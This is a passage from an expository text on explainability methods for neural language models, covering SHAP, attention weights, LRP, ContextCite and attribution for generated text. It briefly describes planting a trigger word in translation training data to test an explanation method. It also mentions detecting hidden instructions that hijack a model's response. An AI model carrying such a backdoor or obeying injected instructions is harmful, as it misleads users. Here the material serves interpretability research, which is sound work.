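| not bad | 0.8 |

The Shapley values for "not bad" come from revealing the words in both possible orders and averaging their effects:

| Order | Effect of "not" | Effect of "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not", then "bad" | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.3 |
| "Bad", then "not" | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

"Bad" gets a score of zero, the same as a word that has no effect on the output. Yet deleting it from "not bad" halves the output, from 0.8 to 0.4. The zero is correct by SHAP's definition, but it is the average of two large effects in opposite directions.

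The words "not" and "bad" are positive only in combination. Alone, they lower the score by 0.1 and 0.4, so if their effects added up, "not bad" would score 0 instead of 0.8. A list with one number per word can't represent that difference. Treating the phrase as a single feature would give it a sensible score of +0.3, but someone would have to know in advance that the words belong together.

Word order causes a similar problem. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and a method that only deletes words never tests the effect of swapping two of them.

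Deleting a word can also change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar. Removing "not" from "The film is not bad" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Removing "film" leaves "The is not bad", and any change in the model's output may be partly due to the broken grammar.

### How models respond to fragments

Sequence models can keep giving the same answer, with high confidence, after most of the words in their input have been deleted. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important remaining word as long as the model's answer stays the same. Given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", one model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When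 the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Questions about such passages shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People's accuracy on these questions fell from 81% to 32%, and their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76% to 41%. When choosing between a fragment from input reduction and one made by deleting words at random, they preferred the input reduction fragment only 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task.

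These fragments are extreme cases, because the procedure searches for the shortest text that preserves the answer. But LIME and SHAP also run the model on fragments, and Kernel SHAP gives a copy that keeps only one word as much weight as a copy that is missing only one. If the model's confidence on fragments means little, the resulting scores may poorly reflect how it handles real sentences.

Importance scores can also change suddenly. In one question, removing only the least important word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

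Another question was where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The passage gave a different practice site for each of the two teams, but "Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word in the question, and deleting it hardly changed the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues regard this as a fault in the model, not the explanation. The low score correctly showed that the model was barely using the one word that determined the answer.

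Training the models further to be uncertain about fragments lessened the problem. The average length of the reduced reading questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed almost the same.

### Sequences of events

Recurrent neural networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a summary of the earlier items in a list of numbers called the hidden state. If Kernel SHAP changes only the latest item, it gives that item all the credit, even when the hidden state mattered more. Treating the hidden state as an extra feature would give it some credit, but all the earlier items would then share a single score.

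*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) makes changes throughout the sequence. It scores an event by replacing all of that event's features with average values, and scores a feature by replacing it with average values in every event. Otherwise, the method is the same as Kernel SHAP.

One test of Shapley values on sequences used a recurrent network that detects when a criminal has taken over a bank account. In one account with 286 events, the network gave the latest transaction a fraud score of 0.84, but that transaction had a Shapley value of only 0.001. The largest value, 0.48, belonged to an event four steps earlier, a change to the account's settings, which came just before a login and another transaction. This pattern is familiar to fraud analysts from stolen accounts. Across all the alerts, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average.

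The client's age also had a high attribution. This was a reason for suspicion, though it could have reflected a real risk, since older people are more often victims of this fraud. An audit later found that the network raised more false alarms for older clients.

Shapley values take a lot of computation for long sequences. The median account had about 139 events, which gives 2¹³⁹ possible combinations, so a sample of 32,000 covers almost none of them. TimeSHAP groups the oldest events if their combined score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.025, the median number of items to score fell from 139 to 14. The scores also became more stable but still varied widely, with their standard deviation over ten runs falling from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean.

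Choosing a replacement value is also difficult. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, point out that a series of measurements has no obvious neutral value. In a heartbeat recording, for example, a run of zeros would itself carry information. They also note that some methods give one moment a high score and the next almost none, which even experts find hard to interpret.

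A later extension, IT-SHAP, explains models that update their prediction at every time step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) applies it to intensive-care records, explaining each prediction by the data available up to that point.

### Passing scores back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which found the source tags in the horse photographs, passes the output back through the network, so it doesn't need to delete any of the input. *Paying Attention to Attention* (Freeman, Merriman and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers adapted LRP to LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, in 2017.

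Each new kind of network needs its own rules for dividing the scores. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, worked them out for Mamba, a state-space model. Like a recurrent network, Mamba carries a state h from one step to the next:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the current input. Aₜ and Bₜ control how much of the old state and the new input the model keeps, and both depend on the input.

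LRP requires the total score to stay the same from layer to layer, much as completeness requires attributions to add up. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common starting point, breaks this rule in Mamba. For example, Mamba multiplies two signals that depend on the same input. If both equal x, the output is x². When x is 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient × input gives 18, twice the output. MambaLRP treats half of the output as a constant, which halves the gradient and gives the correct total of 9.

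It also treats Aₜ and Bₜ as constants. This preserves the total but leaves out a word's effect on how much the model keeps of other words.

MambaLRP nevertheless did well in tests that deleted words in order of their relevance scores, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. On sentences from film reviews, the difference between the two results (higher is better) was 1.98 for MambaLRP, 1.38 for SmoothGrad, 1.19 for the better of two attention-based methods and 0.08 for gradient × input. Without its rule for the state, MambaLRP scored 0.58.

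LRP is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it can't be used on many commercial models because it requires access to the network's internal values.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention seemed to offer explanations without extra computation. A classifier with attention assigns each word's hidden state a weight, where the weights add up to 1, and bases its prediction on the weighted average. Many researchers highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for the prediction.

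Freeman and colleagues tried this with a classifier that decides when an automated airline assistant should hand a chat to a person. The weights were meant to show that person which messages had led to the handover, without the delay that LIME would cause. But in some chats every message had nearly the same weight, so there was nothing to highlight. The weights could also differ clearly after two messages and become almost equal after the third.

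Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. For a recurrent network that classified film reviews, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with the deletion effects. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradients was about 0.65. The correlation was probably lower in the recurrent network because its hidden state for each word also contains information about neighbouring words, so a large weight on "waste" need not mean that the word itself mattered.

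Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For one negative review, the network gave a high weight to "waste" and predicted a 1% probability that the review was positive. They found very different weights, which emphasized "was", that led to the same prediction. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. But for hospital records that indicated diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

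Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each review and did not show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. This worked, although the weights usually could not differ as much as those in the earlier experiment. To test whether the weights contained useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. The table shows this network's F1 scores.

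| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned on its own. The alternative weights were worse than equal weights for both kinds of film review, but as good as the originals for anaemia.

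Another of their tests checked whether the original networks needed attention at all. Making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one set of news articles. If the weights make as little difference to the predictions as they did for those articles, they can hardly explain the predictions.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn against treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Their results show that the weights contain information about which words are useful, but not how much each word affected a particular prediction. Deleting "waste" and running the network again is a more direct way to test whether the word mattered, though the result needs caution if the deletion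 breaks the sentence.

Later work did not settle the question. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes several attempts to make attention more faithful, and cites researchers who questioned the need for this when other methods already score the input. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) bases its conclusion on how well attention helped people understand a model, which is separate from faithfulness. A review cited in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) argues that the answer depends heavily on the language task.

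### Explaining a whole translation

A translation has many output words, and each may depend on different input words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, extended LIME's approach to this case. Instead of deleting words, their method rewrites the sentence:

1. Use a neural network to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, change the numbers slightly, and convert them back into a new sentence. Repeat this about 100 times.
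2. Translate all the new sentences.
3. For each word of the original translation, fit a model that predicts whether it appears in a new translation from which of the original input words are still present.
4. Draw the results as a graph that links input words to output words, and divide it into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

The rewritten sentences are not always better than ones with missing words. "Students said they looked forward to his class" became "Students said they looked around to his class" and, with larger changes, "What having they: visit to his language?" The third step also counts a word as missing when the new translation replaces it with a synonym, which could make a link look stronger or weaker than it is.

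Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the method by planting a fault in an English-to-French system. They took about 6,000 sentence pairs whose French used informal forms such as "tu", and added "However" to the start of each English sentence. They trained the system on these and a million pairs whose English didn't contain "however". When the system translated "However, you might think this is good", it used "tu", and the graph showed a strong link between "However" and "tu". Without "However", the system switched to the formal "vous", which confirmed the link.

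The method also gave plausible results for Microsoft's Azure translation service, where nobody had planted anything. The service tended to translate "doctor" and "talented" with masculine French forms and "charming" with feminine ones, and the graphs linked these words to the gendered words in the translations. The translations already showed the choice of gender, though, and the graphs only suggested which English words had caused it.

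A simple dialogue system answered "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" with "I don't know", which seems sensible. But according to the graph, only "What" and "you" had much effect on the answer. The system had probably learned to connect certain question words with stock replies.

### Captions and questions about pictures

Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an image-captioning model in which a convolutional network processes the image and a recurrent network generates the caption. They computed the gradient of the whole caption's log probability with respect to the last convolutional layer. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the heat map highlighted both but not a nearby woman whom the caption didn't mention.

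The map shows which parts of the image supported the caption, but not how one word led to the next. A captioning system chooses each word using both the image and the words it has already written:

log P(caption) = Σₜ log P(wordₜ | image, earlier words)

A captioning system might write "pizza" after "a man eating a slice of" mainly because that phrase was common in its training captions. The heat map does not score the earlier words, so it cannot show this. A single map for all the words also hides which region supported which word.

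Selvaraju and colleagues found similarly sensible maps for a system that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap, the map for "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. But over 1,374 questions, the maps had a rank correlation of only 0.136 with records of where people looked to find the answer. Even a high correlation would have been evidence only that the maps were plausible to people, not that they were faithful to the model.

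These maps also leave out the question. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a different system answered "yellow" to "What color is the flower?" with a confidence of 0.827, and to just "flower?" with a confidence of 0.819. A heat map highlighting the flower would have looked reasonable in both cases, but would not have shown that the system hardly needed the word "color".

### The missing word "dark"

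Some translation errors arise after the network has processed the input correctly. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *SEQ2SEQ-VIS*, describe a German-to-English system that had to translate this sentence:

*Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird.*

It means "The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets." The system wrote "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out "dunkel", the German for "dark". An analyst used Seq2Seq-Vis to check the five stages of the translation in turn:

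| Stage | What it does | What the analyst found |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Represents each German word in its context as a list of numbers | The most similar examples in the training data mostly contained forms of "dunkel" |
| Decoder | Represents the English words written so far | Similar examples continued with "dark", "darker" or "darkness" |
| Attention | Links the next English word to the relevant German words | The link to "dunkel" after "gets" was very strong |
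| Word prediction | Gives each possible next word a probability | "To" was only slightly more likely than "dark" |
| Search | Compares several partial translations and chooses the best complete one | No partial translation containing "dark" was ever among the candidates |

The last stage, beam search, keeps several candidate translations at each step because the most likely next word doesn't always lead to the most likely sentence. Suppose "to" has a probability of 0.40 and "dark" 0.38, and the best ways of finishing the sentence have probabilities of 0.5 after "to" and 0.9 after "dark". The complete translations then have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.34. A search that keeps only one candidate would drop "dark" and miss the more likely translation, but one that keeps two would find it.

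The analyst concluded that the search had probably kept too few candidates. Seq2Seq-Vis lets the user click on a different next word and have the system continue from there. When the analyst chose "dark", the system produced the correct translation.

This is good evidence that the network could translate the sentence once "dark" was in place. It is weaker evidence that a wider search would have fixed the error, because forcing one word is not the same as keeping more candidates. The word-prediction stage also contributed to the error by ranking "to" above "dark". But the checks narrowed the problem to a decision between two words and gave the developer a specific change to try.

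Scores on the German words could not have located this fault. Strobelt and colleagues mention earlier work that used LRP to score the input of translation systems, and such scores might well have shown that "dunkel" strongly supported "dark". A developer would then have learned that the network had used "dunkel", but not why "dark" was missing from the translation. The search discards candidates after the network has calculated their probabilities, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of those probabilities would not cover that step.

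The words a system has already written can also cause errors. In another example, a poorly trained system wrote "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". Seq2Seq-Vis showed that the decoder had returned to almost the same state after writing the phrase, so it was likely to write it again. Forcing a different next word can break such a loop, but it doesn't make the system less likely to repeat itself in other translations.

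## What do attributions show about a language model that generates text?

A large language model usually writes its response one token at a time, and reads everything it has written so far before it chooses the next token. Models that work this way are autoregressive. The probability of a response y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

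Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and each French word is one token. If the tokens' conditional probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the translation has a probability of about 0.62, their product. The model outputs "chien" at the second step and takes it as part of the input at the third and fourth. A classifier's inputs and outputs are separate, so "the input" is unambiguous. With an autoregressive model, someone who asks which parts of the input mattered has to decide whether to count the words the model wrote itself.

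### Three questions about one translation

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses this translation to separate three questions:

| Question | Output explained | Words that can receive a score |
|---|---|---|
| What predicted "noir", given everything so far? | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words mattered for "noir", with "Le chien est" held fixed? | "noir" | The prompt |
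| Which prompt words mattered for the whole translation? | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt |

For the first question, the generated prefix, "Le chien est", scores highest, which is reasonable because it makes a French adjective likely to come next. For the second question, the model still receives the prefix as input, but the attribution method does not vary or score it. "Black" now scores highest because it determines which adjective the model writes. The third question concerns the sum of the log probabilities of all four French words, so "dog" can also receive a score for its effect on "chien".

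Nguyen calls the choices behind such a question an attribution contract. It specifies the number to explain (such as a probability), what stays fixed, which output to explain, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score. Two methods with different contracts may give different scores without either being wrong.

### The self-attribution fallacy

To see how much the prefix can matter, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a small open language model, as it answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. When every earlier token could receive a score, the average shares were:

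| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Tokens the model had already generated | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The system prompt (general instructions) | 10% |
| Template tokens, which mark where messages begin and end | 36% |

Much of the template tokens' share of the attribution went to the start-of-text token. Language models often attend heavily to this token, even though it carries no content.

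The generated prefix depends on the prompt, so some of the question's influence may reach the next token through the prefix. The 29% therefore doesn't show that the question mattered less than the model's own words. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating scores for the generated prefix as if they showed how much the prompt mattered.

Nguyen gives the example of an engineer investigating a summary that contains an invented fact. The engineer computes attributions for the invented word and finds high scores for the words just before it and low scores for the source document. These scores only show what helped predict the next word, so they don't mean that the document had nothing to do with the error. To find out which part of the document contributed, the engineer should keep the summary generated so far fixed and score only the document. The first result might lead the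 engineer to change how the model chooses its words, and the second to check a particular passage.

Excluding the prefix also changes the ranking of the prompt tokens. The ranking depends as well on whether the attribution explains the output token's logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability), its probability or its log probability.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
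|---|---|---|
| Prefix scored or held fixed | 0.63 | 56% |
| Logit or log probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log probability or probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The last result arises because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline. At any one point on the path, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by the probability itself, so both gradients rank the tokens identically. But this multiplier changes along the path, so parts where the output token is unlikely count for much less when one explains the probability.

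All these figures come from one method and short answers, so the 29% would probably differ for an essay, but the general problem does not depend on the exact share.

### Missing credit in mixture-of-experts models

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This routing can break the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

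Suppose one expert outputs x and another outputs x + 3, and the router switches from the first to the second when x passes 0.5. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 4. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1 and misses the jump of 3, which has no gradient.

Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the experts to those the router had selected for the real input, the gap was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Most of the gap therefore came from switching experts.

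The rankings were still somewhat useful. They beat random rankings for 91% of output tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. How well a ranking did was only weakly related to how far its scores were from adding up. Beating a random order is a weak test, but the result shows that scores can identify relevant tokens even when they don't add up. Nguyen also notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to incomplete scores, though this doesn't make them more informative.

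### ContextCite: a surrogate for the prompt

People often give a language model long documents along with a question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's surrogate to find which passages led to a statement in the response. It divides the documents into sources, usually sentences, and makes altered copies in which each source is equally likely to be kept or removed. For each copy, it computes the probability p that the model would give the original statement, instead of generating a new response. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit, and takes its scores directly from a lasso fit.

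Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every altered copy the same weight, however much text is missing. In one example, the documents contained 98 sentences and ContextCite needed only 32 altered copies. Normally, 32 results are too few to fit 98 coefficients, but they can be enough for the lasso if most of the coefficients are close to zero. In this example, only two sentences had much effect on the response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens and gives the same reason for using the lasso.

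Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news articles to summarise. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log probability of each statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one source at a time. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama but badly on Phi.

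This approach can give credit to two sentences that state the same fact, but it gives almost none to each when many sentences repeat it. Suppose the converted probability is 4 if at least one of two sentences states the fact, and −4 if neither does. Removing one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Among random copies, each sentence makes a difference of 8 in the half where the other is missing, so a surrogate fitted without the lasso's penalty gives each a score of 4. But if ten sentences state the fact, each matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in about one of every 512 copies. Each then gets a score of about 0.02, and the lasso would probably set them all to zero.

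ContextCite looks for sources that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should get a high score, whereas a tool that looks for supporting citations might find nothing. In tests with hidden instructions that hijacked the model's response, ContextCite ranked the malicious text first more than 95% of the time. This is a useful case but a favourable one, since one passage had a large effect and the rest had little.

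### Shapley values for prompts

The computation needed for Shapley values grows quickly with prompt length. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) divides a prompt about flights into 49 parts and estimates their Shapley values by adding them in 1,000 random orders and scoring the prompt after each addition.

| Method | Parts of the prompt | Prompts to score |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 98 | 32 |
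| Removing one part at a time | 98 | 98 |
| Shapley values from 1,000 orders | 49 | About 49,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 49 | About 563 trillion |

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores the tokens in a prompt using only the model's text output, so it works even with a commercial service that returns nothing else. It deletes tokens from the prompt, has the model write a new response each time, and measures how many words the new response shares with the original, giving rarer words more weight. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is in the prompt minus the average when it is absent.

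This measures something different from ContextCite, which keeps the response fixed. It also requires the model to generate a full response for each altered prompt, which takes much longer than scoring an existing one. Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share most of their words, while "Yes" and "Correct" share none.

TokenSHAP uses a simple difference of averages, while Shapley values weight prompts by how many tokens remain, so its scores are not quite Shapley values despite the name. If it used every possible deletion, it would compute the Banzhaf value, a related measure that doesn't satisfy completeness.

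Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings by a language model, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 suggests that noise could account for much of TokenSHAP's lead.

Both methods delete text, which can leave broken sentences. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over the tokens that could have stood in the same place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one:

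score = log [ P(response | prompt) / average P(response | prompt with that token replaced) ]

Suppose "Le chien est noir" has a probability of 0.8 when the dog is black and practically 0 for any other colour. If the model gives "black" a 20% chance of following "The dog is", the average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If an earlier sentence made "black" 95% likely, the score would be only 0.05. As with conditional Shapley values, a token scores low when the rest of the prompt already provides its information. Computing the average exactly requires a model run for every token in the vocabulary, which is far too many for a long prompt.

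### Following influence through the generated text

Holding the prefix fixed can hide part of the prompt's effect. Suppose a maths problem includes the sentence "Ana has 12 apples", and the model's reasoning begins by repeating it. The model can then take the 12 from its own reasoning, so deleting the sentence from the prompt may barely change the probability of the final answer.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE to measure the prompt's indirect influence through earlier output. CAGE uses any existing attribution method to score how much the prompt and all earlier output affect each new piece of text. It then replaces negative scores with zero, scales the rest to add up to 1, and passes influence back along every path to the prompt.

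Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes a reasoning step and then an answer:

| Text | Influence of A | Influence of B | Influence of the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

B has more direct influence on the answer than A (0.3 compared with 0.1), but A has more total influence because it provides 0.8 of the reasoning step, which provides 0.6 of the answer. A's total influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and B's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

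Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four small Llama and Qwen models. In one test, they used maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose score was within 50% of an equal share. They also ran deletion tests on the prompt's sentences. The table shows some of the maths results for Qwen 3 8B.

| Attribution method | Coverage, direct (higher is better) | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion, direct (lower is better) | Deletion, CAGE |
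|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sentences | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| Replacing sentences with likely text | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in all 40 deletion comparisons on maths problems and all 40 on a set of factual claims and multi-step questions. This is consistent evidence that the indirect paths matter. The coverage test is less convincing because it assumes that a model should rely about equally on every relevant sentence, while a faithful explanation may show unequal reliance.

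CAGE also cannot show that a sentence counted against an answer, because it discards negative scores. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them made the results much worse, since positive and negative influences can cancel out or grow as they pass through many steps.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the negative scores but computes them differently. It keeps the response fixed and runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which each token to be explained is replaced with an end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in the response's log probability among those tokens in one backward pass through the network.

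At each operation, DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the gradient at the original input. In the "falling" temperature model, the gradient at 39°C is −3, but the average slope from 37°C is +3, which over 2°C gives the correct total change of 6. The scores therefore add up to the measured difference, but they do not show what a small edit to the prompt would do.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 examples, using Qwen3-8B. In one version of the deletion test, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks. On maths problems it scored 0.232 (lower is better), against 0.349 for FlashTrace, which traces importance back through generated tokens. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks where the model had to look up several keys in a long text, but DeltaTrace was better at locating the relevant sentences in all six lookup tasks.

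### HETA and Jacobian Scopes

A gradient can be zero even when a larger change would matter. For f(x) = x², the gradient at 0 is 0, but moving x to 1 raises the output by 1. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, therefore add information about curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. HETA combines three measurements for each token:

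score = M × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × I)

In HETA, M is the share of attention-based information that flows from the token to the output, S measures curvature, and I measures how much the model's prediction changes when the token is hidden. Curvature helps with x², but not where a function is nearly flat over a wide range, because both its slope and its curvature are close to zero there. In such cases, HETA has to rely on hiding the token.

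To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 texts that each joined part of a story to a passage containing the answer to a science question. A good explanation should give attribution to the science passage and not to the story, so their measure subtracts the story's share of the attribution from the science passage's share. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, and the next best method scored between 3.35 and 3.78. These figures are hard to interpret because HETA's attributions are never negative and the shares are defined as adding up to 1, which means HETA could not score above 1.

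HETA also scored much better than other methods on two common faithfulness measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. On one task with the model GPT-J, its Soft-NC was 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next best method. HETA needs more time and memory, especially for long texts. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, Pramanik and colleagues calculated curvature only in the last six layers.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use gradients alone but let the user choose which aspect of the prediction to explain. Just before it predicts a token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, y. Let Jₜ be the matrix of gradients of y with respect to token t. The token's influence is the length of a vector:

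influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

The direction v determines what the attribution explains. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of a chosen word, Fisher Scope uses the one that most changes the probabilities of all possible next words, and Temperature Scope uses the one that changes the model's confidence. In one example, Semantic Scope traced a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

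Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on six models with two tasks: predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. They blanked out the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the drop in the correct word's log probability. For each of the 12 combinations of model and task, they compared the best scope with the better of two older gradient methods. The scope was significantly better in 10, Integrated Gradients was better in one, and one result was inconclusive.

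Many of the differences were small. For Llama 3.2 1B on the first task, the average drops were 0.26 for random tokens, 1.28 for gradient × input and 1.32 for both Fisher and Temperature Scope. Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, given that neither takes the correct word into account. They may therefore be useful when a prompt has many acceptable continuations.

The scopes are also fast. In one example, the extra computation took 0.027 seconds, less than half the time it took to run the model once. But the scores are vector lengths, which are never negative, so they don't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

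### How deletion tests can mislead

Soft-NC and Soft-NS, the measures on which HETA did so well, use attribution scores between 0 and 1 as probabilities. Soft-NS keeps each word in the text with a probability equal to its score, and the model's prediction should change little. Soft-NC instead removes each word with that probability, and the prediction should change a lot.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this rewards methods for giving every word a high score. If one method scores every word twice as high as another method does, Soft-NS keeps twice as many words on average, even though both methods rank the words identically. The table shows some of the paper's results for film reviews and a Llama model.

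| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores outperformed all three real methods, apparently because they kept more of the review. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average.

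With this correction, every method beat random scores on Soft-NS on average, but none was clearly the best. On Soft-NC, random scores still beat attention, Value Zeroing and one other method on average for Llama. Huang and Chan's own method came first for both models they tested. In their example curves, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models need more context or the methods rank the most important words wrongly.

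They did not test HETA, so it is unclear how much of its lead on the original measures came from the size of its scores. The deletion tests of CAGE, DeltaTrace and Jacobian Scopes avoid this problem because they remove words in rank order.

Ranked deletion has other problems. Feng and colleagues found that models can respond strangely to fragments. A test may also favour methods that remove text the same way it does. For instance, Walker and Ewetz replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens in their deletion tests, and several of the attribution methods they compared used the same token as a replacement or baseline.

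Nguyen recommends that the test change only the features that could receive a score, and that it measure the probability of the original response. If the model writes a new response after each deletion, the test no longer measures how those features affected the original one.

### Reasoning traces and agents

Many language models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. An attribution for the whole output can differ greatly from one for the answer alone. Suppose that hiding a sentence in the prompt lowers the log probability of each of 2,000 reasoning tokens by 0.05 and that of the answer by 3. The answer accounts for only 3% of the total drop of 103, so a high score for the sentence may mostly reflect its effect on the wording of the trace. If the answer is what matters, it is better to explain it separately, preferably with a method that follows influence through the trace.

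An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by searching files or sending emails. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's run into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, so that an attribution method can score each one. These scores are much easier to read than scores for many thousands of tokens.

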